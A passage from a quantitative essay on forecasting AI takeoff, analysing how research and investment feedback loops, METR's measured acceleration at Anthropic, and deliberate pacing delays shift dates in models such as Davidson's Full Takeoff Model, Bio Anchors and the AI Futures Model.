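ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, modelled this second kind of judgement separately. In his baseline, AI improves at it by 0.5 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, compared with 3 for the judgement that is easier to measure. AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks then arrives in February 2029. If both kinds of judgement improve equally fast, it arrives in June 2027. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI can choose experiments well, but a forecaster who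 applies its three-month doubling time to all research judgement could be more than a year too early.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

A forecaster can measure whether AI progress as a whole has accelerated, instead of adding up separate speed-ups. Staff from METR spent 11 weeks doing this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how they studied internal performance data for released and unreleased models, along with training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

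One estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, with about 80% of the current acceleration tentatively attributed to AI. METR would not have been surprised by a figure from 1.3x to 3x. The result ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

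Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The acceleration becomes visible when the unreleased models are included.

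Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the uplift needed to explain the doubled pace. Training compute hasn't accelerated in the same way, so software progress must be about two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or about 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she suggests the uplift needed by now may be about 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x from internal models. The two figures are close, but staff reports have been poor evidence before, and Cotra regards her own figure as very uncertain.

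Cotra's calculation assumes that experimental compute keeps growing along its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers get faster. Accounting for that extra compute lowers AI's direct share of the acceleration below half. METR found that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but experimental compute could still explain part of it because it is a separate part of the budget.

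If Tadepalli is right, part of the feedback belongs to the investment loop, in which Anthropic buys the compute because AI has made its researchers more productive. A forecaster who attributed all of the acceleration to the research loop would overestimate how much AI could speed up research without new chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces regular measures of how much research AI performs and how the company divides its compute, which should make it easier to tell how much each loop contributes.

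Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's results as a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. In even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of reaching that level by November was less than 4%. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7x figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later, because this excluded many simulations in which the acceleration had grown faster between May and November.

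Filtering simulations like this lets a modeller set many uncertain parameters at once. But when fewer than 4% of simulations match, the forecast depends on combinations of inputs the modeller had considered very unlikely, and the equations may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues are looking for changes to the model that would explain the mismatch. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so better benchmarks may not help much.

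### Measuring the investment loop

Investment is easier to observe than uplift. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, 2026). Together, that is up to $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025. Davidson guessed that world spending on AI chips would grow by about 26% a year once investors recognised AI's potential. The four companies' spending covers more than chips, but his guess still looks too low for 2026.

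AI developers' spending has grown even faster. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

To call this a loop, a forecaster has to show that better AI increases revenue. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached the $10 billion range. By August, the AI Futures Project had found that revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and AI was then gaining about 15 points a year. A forecaster can use this relationship to make revenue depend on capability instead of the date, but it probably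 overstates the effect of capability, since revenue also depends on how much compute a company sets aside for customers and how much profit it makes on each sale. The AI Futures Project expected revenue growth to slow and used a rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

#### Revenue and expectations

Only spending funded by AI revenue shows that the investment loop is already complete. The rest depends on investors' belief that AI will earn more later. They may well be right, but they could stop investing even if AI kept improving, or invest more before it had improved at all.

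The accounts don't separate the two, but they give some idea of the proportions. Anthropic's compute bill is close to $40 billion a year. Even if all of it went to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, it would equal only about 5% of their planned capital spending for 2026. These companies also have other AI customers, and data centres last several years, so one year's sales don't need to cover one year's construction. Still, AI revenue probably pays for only a minority of the construction. The four companies also have large profits from advertising, software and retail, but those profits no longer cover all the spending. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they are spending more than their operations bring in.

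Anthropic's spending is closer to a completed loop, because its revenue comes from selling AI. But it also sold shares to the public in 2026, at $83 each according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), and the buyers were paying for future profits. A modeller could let one part of investment follow AI revenue and another follow expected revenue. GATE represents the second part with its far-sighted planner. That part needs a wide range of possible values, including a fall in investment.

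#### From money to chips

Higher spending doesn't guarantee faster growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth has therefore fallen from about 0.8 OOMs a year to 0.4, even though AI has become far more useful.

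If the investment loop were strong enough to keep accelerating compute growth, the growth rate should have risen, but it fell. This suggests that modellers should account for construction, chip prices and limited factory capacity before converting an 80% rise in capital spending into faster compute growth. Investors may still have been responding to AI, and growth might have fallen much further without them.

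### Counting the same feedback twice

Suppose people working alone would improve algorithms by 0.4 OOMs a year, and AI makes them 1.25 times as fast. The observed rate is then 0.5. A modeller who takes 0.5 as the human rate and then adds the research loop multiplies by 1.25 again and starts the forecast at 0.625. To avoid counting the speed-up twice, the modeller has to divide the observed rate by the current speed-up before adding the loop.

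The AI Futures Model contained a less obvious version of this mistake, which the AI Futures Project corrected in August 2026. The old code assumed that current progress matched what human researchers would have achieved without AI. It therefore underestimated how much effective compute had grown while AI's coding abilities improved, and overestimated how much improvement each additional order of magnitude would bring.

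An example with invented numbers shows how this made the forecast too early. Suppose the length of coding task that AI can complete doubles three times a year. Human researchers alone would add 1 OOM of effective compute a year, but with AI's help they add 1.2. The old method assumes 3 doublings per OOM. The simulation then includes AI's help and adds 1.2 OOMs a year, so it produces 3.6 doublings a year instead of 3. The corrected method divides 3 doublings by 1.2 OOMs to get 2.5 doublings per OOM. If the milestone is nine doublings away, the mistake brings it forward from three years to two and a half, even if AI speeds up research no further.

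The AI Futures Project listed the correction among minor code changes, and its effect was modest while AI contributed little to progress. If AI is already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a forecaster who adds the feedback loop to the observed trend counts that speedup twice and starts with a growth rate 70% too high. Fitting the trend only to years before AI helped much would also avoid the double counting, but data from those years are increasingly out of date.

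The investment loop can be double-counted in the same way, so a modeller who starts from the 2.5-fold growth in computing power should add only changes in how strongly investors respond.

### What deliberate pauses would do

The strength of the research loop also determines how much a company delays progress by keeping new AI out of its research. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two such measures. One postpones pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The other is an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

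Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model underestimates the delay slightly. The estimate is so small because research continues in the meantime. Staff can keep testing algorithms in smaller runs, and they still have the AI that Anthropic has already trained. When the large run finally starts, it can use everything they have learned since November. Anthropic loses mainly the extra help that the new model would have given during those six weeks:

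days lost ≈ 42 × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

By this simplified formula, a loss of two and a half days means the new model would have made research about 6% faster. If the model would have doubled research speed, the same delay would have set research back three weeks. The small estimate therefore implies a small improvement from one model to the next, but AI's total contribution to research could still be large.

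A waiting period delays progress more because it applies to every new model. If research speed doubled every five months, a laboratory using AI that was always 14 days out of date would work about 6% more slowly, and after eight months it would be about two weeks behind. Lifland similarly estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that superintelligence arrives 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. The similar results aren't independent confirmation, because both analyses use the AI Futures Project's modelling.

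Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. Even if research stopped during each wait, six generations of models would add a delay of only 12 weeks. The waiting period could still improve measurements of the feedback, because METR or another outside group could compare the pace of research just before and just after staff start using each new model. The comparison wouldn't rely on asking staff how much faster they feel, although they would need time to learn what the new model could do.

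## Calculating how many years feedback can save

How much a research speed-up changes a forecast depends on how long the speed-up lasts before the milestone. Feedback begins only when AI starts to help with research, so it can save at most the time that progress from that point to the milestone would otherwise have taken.

Suppose a threshold model puts the milestone in 2038, and AI would start to help in 2030. However helpful the AI is, the milestone can't arrive before 2030, so feedback can save at most eight years.

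In symbols, let x be effective compute in OOMs, a the level at which AI starts to help, and b the level the milestone requires. Without feedback, effective compute grows by v OOMs a year. AI multiplies that rate by s. Both v and s can change as x rises:

years saved = ∫ₐᵇ (1/v − 1/(s × v)) dx ≤ ∫ₐᵇ (1/v) dx

Each OOM takes 1/v years without feedback and 1/(s × v) years with it, and the integral adds up the differences. The right-hand side is the time the whole stretch would take without feedback. The saving approaches that total only if s is very large throughout.

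Feedback can save at most the time between when AI would start to help and when the milestone would arrive, with both dates taken from the forecast without feedback. In the simplified Bio Anchors calculation, compute reaches the medium-horizon requirement in about 2050. If AI starts to help 4 OOMs below the requirement, it starts in about 2035 or 2036, so feedback could save at most 14 years. The ten-year difference between Cotra's and Davidson's medians is within that limit, so feedback could explain it, but the calculation doesn't show that it does. A 20-year difference would mean that something else had changed too.

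### A worked example

The limit is usually well above the actual saving. The arithmetic below is a simplified illustration, not the output of any published model. It starts from Davidson's effective FLOP gap of 4 OOMs and his average speed of 0.5 OOMs a year without automation. In this example, AI's share of tasks rises evenly from 20% to 100% across the gap, and AI multiplies the growth of effective compute by 1/(1 − share).

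| Part of the gap | AI's share at the midpoint | Years without feedback | Years with feedback | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First OOM | 30% | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Second OOM | 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Third OOM | 70% | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Fourth OOM | 90% | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Whole gap | 60% | 8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

With this speed-up, the calculation reduces to a simple rule:

years saved = AI's average share of tasks × years the stretch takes without feedback

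Here the saving is 60% of 8 years, or 4.8 years. More than a third of it comes from the last OOM, where AI does 80% to 100% of the tasks. Nobody has yet measured how fast research would go with that much automation. A forecaster predicting when AI will do 60% of tasks would use only the first two rows, which save 1.6 years out of 4.

The crossing is 2.5 times as fast with feedback, the same figure as in Davidson's simulations. The notes that Open Philanthropy published with his report explain this figure with a toy model. An object travels from 1 to 0 at a speed of 1/x, where x is the distance left. It covers the final fraction f of the route 2/f times as fast as it would at a constant speed of 1, which is 2.5 times as fast when f is 0.8.

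The toy model is the same calculation as the table, with x as the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The agreement with the full simulation is partly luck, because the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) includes some effects that make AI's help weaker than 1/(1 − share) and others that make it stronger. Its times are also longer because it includes delays that the 8-year estimate leaves out. With best-guess inputs, the crossing takes about 12 years without automation and 5 with it.

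### When effective compute grows faster

Astral Codex Ten reports a more recent growth rate for effective compute of 10.7-fold a year, or about 1.03 OOMs. At that rate, crossing the same 4-OOM gap takes 3.9 years without feedback. AI's average share is still 60%, so feedback saves about 2.3 years and shortens the crossing to 1.6 years.

That assumes AI speeds up everything that goes into effective compute, including spending and chip production. If it speeds up only software, the saving is smaller. The 10.7-fold annual growth is the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute (0.56 OOMs) and 3.0-fold growth in software efficiency (0.48 OOMs). In the first OOM, AI raises software growth to 0.48/0.7, or 0.68 OOMs a year, while physical compute growth stays at 0.56. That OOM then takes 0.81 years, and the next three take 0.66, 0.47 and 0.19 years. The total is 2.1 years, so feedback saves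 about 1.75 years.

Faster growth therefore makes the model's structure matter less, at least in years. With a 4-OOM gap and 10.7-fold growth, research feedback within the gap can account for at most 3.9 years of any disagreement, however strong the feedback is. A wider gap makes the structure matter more. At 6 OOMs, crossing the gap takes 5.8 years without feedback, and feedback saves 3.5 of them under the simple rule.

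If compute growth slows, the limit rises again, by an amount that depends on whether software progress slows too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as partly dependent on investment in compute. If physical compute grows half as many OOMs per year, the 4-OOM gap takes 5.3 years to close without feedback when software growth is unchanged, and 7.7 years when software growth also halves. But a forecaster who thinks software depends that heavily on compute should also expect less of a speedup from AIs doing research, so feedback wouldn't necessarily save more years.

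### Diminishing returns

The simple rule treats the speed-up as permanent. But if AI helps researchers reach a level of software years early, they have to make the next improvement with the staff and computers of that earlier year.

Kwa's software equation for METR can show how much this matters. If β is 0.65, the middle of his range, and all effective compute is treated as software, research gets about 400 times harder across a 4-OOM gap. Without feedback, people must roughly double research output every year to keep progress at 0.5 OOMs a year. AI multiplies that output by 1/(1 − share), as before, but it doesn't make the human staff or the supply of chips grow any sooner.

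If T is the crossing time without feedback and h is the factor by which research gets harder, the time with feedback is:

T × ln(1 + 0.8 × (h − 1 − ln h) / ln h) / ln h

For the 4-OOM gap, this gives 5.3 years, so the saving falls from 4.8 years to 2.7. The effect grows with the size of the gap:

| Gap in OOMs | Years without feedback | Years saved under the simple rule | Years saved with diminishing returns |
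|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 16 | 9.6 | 3.6 |

Open Philanthropy's notes also warn that the simple sum, though roughly right for a very narrow gap, may greatly overstate the speed for a wide one. A wider gap still saves more years, but each extra OOM saves less time.

Davidson's own comparison with Bio Anchors has a similar pattern. The FTM's date is 5 years earlier with a gap of 3 OOMs, 6 years earlier with 4, and 8 years earlier with 6. The comparison is rough because the training requirement also rises from case to case and higher spending causes some of the shift.

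### How much each automated task helps

Research output may also rise by a factor larger or smaller than 1/(1 − share). *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes a separate penalty for researchers working in parallel, which reduces how much AI helps. Substitution between tasks increases how much it helps, because extra AI work can partly make up for scarce human work.

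Both can be represented by an exponent p, so that AI multiplies growth by 1/(1 − share)^p. The crossing time then shrinks to 0.8^p/(1 + p) of its original length. For the original 8-year crossing, ignoring the diminishing returns above, the results are:

| Exponent p | Where the value comes from | Years with feedback | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Labour's effect on research output in the middle of Kwa's range | 6.3 | 1.7 |
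| 0.5 | Illustration of a strong penalty for parallel work | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | The worked example | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | Upper limit for coding work in the AI Futures Model | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 3 | Upper limit with Davidson's best guess for substitution | 1.0 | 7.0 |

Depending on the exponent, the saving ranges from 1.7 to 7 years, with the gap, the requirement and the baseline growth rate held fixed. The dispute over bottlenecks in research is largely about this exponent, which affects the saving more than whether the gap is 3 or 4 OOMs.

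### Help that starts before the 20% point

Davidson calls his 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, and AI can help before it reaches that point. In the FTM's best-guess scenario, automation starts about 2 OOMs below the 20% point. Those 2 OOMs take 4 years at 0.5 OOMs a year, so the limit rises from 8 years to 12. The actual saving rises by only about 0.4 years, because AI's average share over this earlier stretch is about 10%.

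The crossing shortens more if AI can already do a share of research tasks at the start. If that share starts at 40%, as in Davidson's example, and rises evenly to 100% across the gap, the crossing takes 2.4 years instead of 3.2. In Davidson's simulations, allowing for the possibility that research is easier to automate cuts the median crossing from about 4 years to 3.

Part of this stretch is probably already over, and today's growth rate includes AI's current contribution. If a forecast starts from that rate, only further acceleration can make the predicted date earlier.

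Suppose AI now does 40% of research tasks, which makes research 1.67 times as fast, and 3 OOMs remain. Human researchers alone would need 6 years to cover them. The same 3 OOMs would take 3.6 years at today's assisted pace, and 1.8 years if automation keeps rising evenly over them to 100%. Under the worked example's assumptions, further feedback halves the time left at today's pace, whatever AI's current share of tasks. A threshold forecast that extrapolates the current trend can therefore be much closer to a feedback forecast than a threshold forecast based on human progress alone.

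### Adding the investment loop

Investment can add to the saving in two ways. One is faster economic growth, but the extra 4 percentage points a year in Davidson's example add only about 0.017 OOMs a year to training compute. Over 8 years that comes to 0.14 OOMs, or about three months of progress.

Investors can also put a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Davidson's simple estimate allows 1 OOM for this and assumes progress through the other 3 at about 0.4 OOMs a year. At that rate, that OOM would have taken 2.5 years, so using a larger share of chips saves far more time than the extra economic growth does.

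The savings from investment and research overlap. At 0.4 OOMs a year, a 4-OOM gap takes 10 years without either feedback loop. Research feedback alone saves 6 years under the simple rule. If investors respond by supplying the first OOM immediately, that saves 2.5 years without research feedback. Both loops together save 7.75 years, less than the sum of 8.5, because AI would already have shortened the time needed for the first OOM.

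Applying the limit to investment takes more care, because investors can act on what they expect, as the planner in *GATE* does. In such a model, the stretch has to start when expectations first raise spending, which may be the first year of the forecast. If it is, the limit is the whole time to the milestone and rules out very little.

### Why a wider gap brings the milestone forward

Critics of Davidson's model have found it odd that, with the final requirement fixed, widening the gap slows takeoff (the period between 20% and 100% automation) but makes full automation arrive sooner.

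This happens because AI starts helping earlier. Suppose full automation is 8 OOMs away and the assumptions are those of the worked example, with no help from AI before the 20% point:

| Gap in OOMs | Years until AI can do 20% of tasks | Years from 20% to 100% | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 8.8 |

Each extra order of magnitude in the gap replaces 2 years of unaided progress with 0.8 years of assisted progress, so takeoff gets 0.8 years longer and full automation comes 1.2 years sooner. The ratio is about the same in the full simulation, where shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three.

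This result assumes everything else stays fixed, but evidence for a wide gap often changes other inputs too. If a forecaster learns that the hardest tasks are harder than expected, the final requirement rises while the 20% point stays the same. In the example, raising the requirement by 2 OOMs widens the gap from 4 to 6 OOMs, and full automation takes 12.8 years instead of 11.2. Davidson partly accounts for this by correlating high requirements with wide gaps in his simulations.

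Slow takeoff might also mean that AI is less useful in research than the model assumes. With a 6-OOM gap and an exponent of 0.21 instead of 1, full automation takes about 13.5 years, which is longer than with the 4-OOM gap and an exponent of 1. So slower takeoff means earlier AI if only the gap changes, but this doesn't reliably hold in the real world.

The FTM is built so that the gap between the 20% point and the final requirement also sets the spacing of easier tasks below 20%. With a 4-OOM gap, AI can do 5% of tasks about 1.4 OOMs before it can do 20%, but with a 7-OOM gap it can do so 2.5 OOMs before. Raising the final requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP while holding the 20% point fixed therefore brings the wake-up in investment forward by about two and a half years, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about easy tasks. A modeller who wants to test the gap alone should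 set the requirements below 20% separately.

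## Changing the structure and keeping the inputs

Davidson ran the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) with AI automation switched on and then off, and compared how long it took to go from 20% to 100% automation in each case. His better-known comparison of the FTM with Bio Anchors needs correcting before anyone can use it to estimate the effect of feedback.

### The FTM and Bio Anchors

The medians of 2043 and 2053 come from runs with many different inputs. Davidson also compares the two models on single best guesses, at three levels of the training requirement:

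| Training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors date | FTM date | Shift as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10^36 | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10^39 | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

The last row lists a shift of 8 years, but its dates, 2062 for Bio Anchors and 2050 for the FTM, are 12 years apart. Any one of the three numbers could be the misprint, since 8 years would be right if Bio Anchors gave 2058 or the FTM gave 2054. If the true shift is 8 years, the shift grows slowly as the requirement rises, whereas a 12-year shift would be double the one in the second row. The middle row is consistent and uses Davidson's central guess, so its 6 years is the safest figure.

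Davidson attributes about 6 years to AI speeding up progress before full automation, and about 2 years to faster growth in spending on the largest training run. These add up to 8 years, but the middle row shows only 6. The FTM also includes factors that make its dates later, which by this arithmetic must add about 2 years. Slower hardware progress is probably one of them. After wake-up, FLOP per dollar in the FTM at first doubles about every three years, compared with every two and a half in Bio Anchors.

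Davidson's figure of 6 years includes the effect of extra chip spending from faster economic growth as well as the effect of the research loop.

The medians differ by 10 years, compared with 6 in the middle row. One likely reason is that developers in the FTM can make up for a smaller training run by giving AI longer to think. Davidson lists this among the causes of the ten-year difference but leaves it out of his breakdown of the best-guess shift. He estimates in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that this tradeoff could bring the date forward by about 5 years at a requirement of 10^36 FLOP. Someone using a threshold model could get much the same result by lowering the training requirement.

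Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from the FTM, gives a median date of 2038.3 for automating 20% of cognitive tasks and 2043.3 for automating all of them. Those dates are 5 years apart, but the median time between the two milestones is 2.9 years. Likewise, the ten years between the FTM and Bio Anchors may not be the time a typical run would save.

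### Whether faster spending counts as structure

A threshold model could use the same hand-set growth rates that produce the 2 years from faster spending, even though those years look like feedback because they depend on the wake-up.

In the simplified Bio Anchors calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, spending reaches its $200 billion ceiling in 2040, when effective compute is still 2.2 OOMs short of the requirement. Spending then grows by 3% a year, so effective compute gains 0.23 OOMs a year and meets the requirement in about 2050. If spending instead doubled every three years after 2040, as world spending on chips does in the FTM, effective compute would gain 0.32 OOMs a year and the date would move to 2047. That shift is slightly larger than the 2 years Davidson reports, even though spending in this calculation doesn't respond to AI. Most of the 2 years therefore comes from a different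 spending assumption.

The timing of the acceleration remains structural. The median wake-up date in the FTM is 2036.6, but the wake-up comes before 2028.7 in a fifth of runs and after 2055.3 in another fifth. Scheduling the same acceleration for 2036 in every run would hardly change the central run, but the money would arrive years too late in runs with early wake-ups and decades too soon in those with late ones. The wake-up rule therefore affects the spread of dates more than the middle of the range.

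### Correcting for the milestone and the requirement

Davidson writes in his summary that the two models use the same distribution of training requirements, but he makes two adjustments to it, one of which moves the FTM's date earlier and the other later.

The tenfold increase for the stricter milestone makes the date later, which hides some of the effect of feedback. The length of the delay depends on the model. In the simplified Bio Anchors calculation, an extra OOM delays the date by 4.3 years after 2040. In the FTM the delay is about 2 years, judging by the first two rows of the table, although the gap also widens between those rows. The FTM's milestone also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of every worker, but this hardly changes the date. The median date for training AI that can do every task is 2043.2, a tenth of a year before the date for full automation.

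Suppose the probability of compute requirements beyond evolution's is cut from 10% to 4%, and the freed 6 percentage points are spread proportionally over the other requirements. The median then moves about 2 years earlier, from 2052 to 2050, when Cotra's original distribution reaches about 47%.

The 2053 median appears to use Cotra's original distribution, since it is close to her own 2052. If it does, applying both of Davidson's changes to Bio Anchors would move its median to about 2055, 12 years after the FTM's. Undoing both changes in the FTM would leave its median within about a year of 2043, because the extra OOM delays the median less in that model. So if both models include the changes, or neither does, their medians are roughly 9 to 12 years apart. The ten-year figure therefore still roughly holds, but it includes the effects of the faster spending and the extra thinking time.

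The two models differ much more about late dates than about early ones. Bio Anchors gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and the FTM reaches 10% in 2029. Bio Anchors gives only 78% by 2100, whereas the FTM reaches 80% in 2070. Feedback has little time to act when the compute requirement is low, because available compute meets it soon after AI becomes useful. The altered distribution of requirements explains some of the late difference. The FTM gives an 89% chance by 2100, 11 points more than Bio Anchors, and up to 6 of those points could come from the lower probability of requirements beyond evolution's.

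### Switching off automation inside the FTM

The FTM's best-guess crossing time is about 12 years without automation and 5 with it. This comparison isolates the effect of automation much better than the comparison with Bio Anchors does, because the requirement, the milestone and the rules for human investment all stay the same.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the results for five scenarios. Short, medium and long refer to timelines, and the other labels describe whether the inputs favour a fast or a slow takeoff:

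| Scenario | Years with AI automation | Years without it | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

The same change in structure saves half a year in the aggressive scenario and 48 years in the long one. The aggressive scenario leaves little room for savings because the crossing takes less than a year even without AI's help. AI makes the smallest proportional difference in the conservative scenario, probably because conservative inputs also include stronger bottlenecks from work that AI can't do.

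These times cover tasks in the general economy. Davidson also measured the time from when AI can automate 20% of research tasks to when it can automate all of them. For the medium best guess, this takes 5.5 years with automation and 12.5 without. The proportional speed-up on this measure is smaller in every scenario, from 1.5 to 3.2 times. The measurement starts earlier, so it includes more of the period when AI isn't yet much help. Davidson's overall figure of 2.5 times summarises these results.

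#### From a faster crossing to an earlier date

The FTM's best-guess date for full automation is 2044. The crossing from 20% to full automation takes 5 years, so AI can automate 20% of tasks in about 2039. If automation stopped helping then, the crossing would take 12 to 14 years and end between 2051 and 2053. The feedback loop therefore saves 7 to 9 years, more than the 6 years in Davidson's breakdown. The true saving would be slightly higher, since AI gives some help before the 20% point.

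The two estimates differ because Bio Anchors isn't the same as the FTM without automation. The FTM's date without automation would be one to three years later than the Bio Anchors date of 2050, even though the FTM assumes more spending on training. Its other assumptions must therefore slow progress, and when progress is slower, the feedback loop can shorten the timeline by more years. For Davidson's inputs, 7 to 9 years is the better estimate of automation's effect, because so little else changes.

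This test can't separate the research loop from AI's effect on the economy, because Davidson switched off both. A simplified version of his equations gives some idea of which comes first. In software research, AI's contribution to the growth of inputs is roughly:

share of tasks automated × growth rate of effective compute

Davidson assumes that effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, while human inputs to software research grow at 25%. Under these assumptions, AI's contribution is larger once it has automated 25% of tasks. The threshold is about the same for hardware research. It is about 45% for spending on chips, partly because machines and buildings, which AI doesn't replace, account for half of economic output in the model. Bottlenecks would raise all of these thresholds.

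AI becomes the main source of growth in research some time before it becomes the main source of growth in chip spending, which suggests that the research loop accounts for most of the 7 to 9 years. But Davidson deliberately made the economic part weak. In the model, AI speeds up chip manufacturing only as much as the rest of the economy, whereas in practice companies would probably direct a lot of AI labour to expanding chip production.

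### A weaker loop in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project changed the strength of a loop without removing it. Its earlier model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, and dated the arrival of a superhuman coder. This is AI as productive as a company's coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. With median inputs, the old model gives January 2027 and the AI Futures Model (AIFM) gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year delay as follows:

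| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| Research now needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Other inputs, mostly about how fast AI's time horizon grows | 1 year |

Both dates assume that the length of coding tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. If growth is only exponential in the old model, the old model's date is September 2028, and the delay is about three and a quarter years.

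The first row corrects two problems in the old model. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The developers hadn't noticed this assumption.

The old model also overestimated how much AI speeds up research before it reaches the superhuman coder milestone. It interpolated between the developers' estimates of the speed-up from today's AI and the speed-up from a superhuman coder. The interpolation used a logarithmic scale, so if the speed-up rose from 1x to 16x, it would be 4x when AI was halfway to the milestone in OOMs of effective compute. The AIFM instead calculates the speed-up from its equations for coding and experiments, which give much lower intermediate values. About half of this difference comes from a bug in the old interpolation, and the rest comes from the choice of an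 optimistic method.

The 2 years are the difference between a strong loop and a weaker one. Removing the loop from the old model altogether would have delayed the date further, so the loop brought that model's date forward by at least 2 years. The year from experiment compute is also structural, because experiment compute limits how much extra research AI labour can produce. The remaining 2 years come from inputs. By this count, structure explains 3 of the 5 years, but part of that comes from a programming mistake rather than a view about AI.

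Evidence from 2026 supports only part of the correction. Research gets harder as software improves, so the old model needed diminishing returns however much AI currently contributes. But the lower speed-ups before the milestone now look doubtful, because the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic was larger than in almost all of the AI Futures Project's August simulations. This suggests that AI's early contribution in the AIFM was too small.

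The AIFM also changed what happens after the superhuman coder arrives. Once AI had fully automated research in the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the AIFM's median case, research taste alone would make each doubling take longer than the last. Only 17% of the AIFM's simulations are as aggressive as the old model on this measure. The AIFM partly makes up for this by letting the company's compute keep growing. These changes affect the date of superintelligence, but they take effect too late to explain any of the five-year delay.

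### Switching off the loop in a simpler model

Kwa's simplification of the AIFM is easy to run with and without feedback, because the whole research loop acts through one term, 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Holding that term at its January 2026 value switches off further feedback. AI still becomes more capable, but laboratories never give it a larger share of their research. With feedback left on and every input in the middle of its range, the model predicts that AI can do 99% of research tasks in early 2033.

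Solving the equations this way delays the predicted date of 99% automation by only about eight months, to autumn 2033. Removing AI's current help as well adds another month or two. If human and AI labour matter as much as Kwa's ranges allow, the loop brings the date forward by about 14 months.

The saving is far smaller than in the FTM for several reasons:

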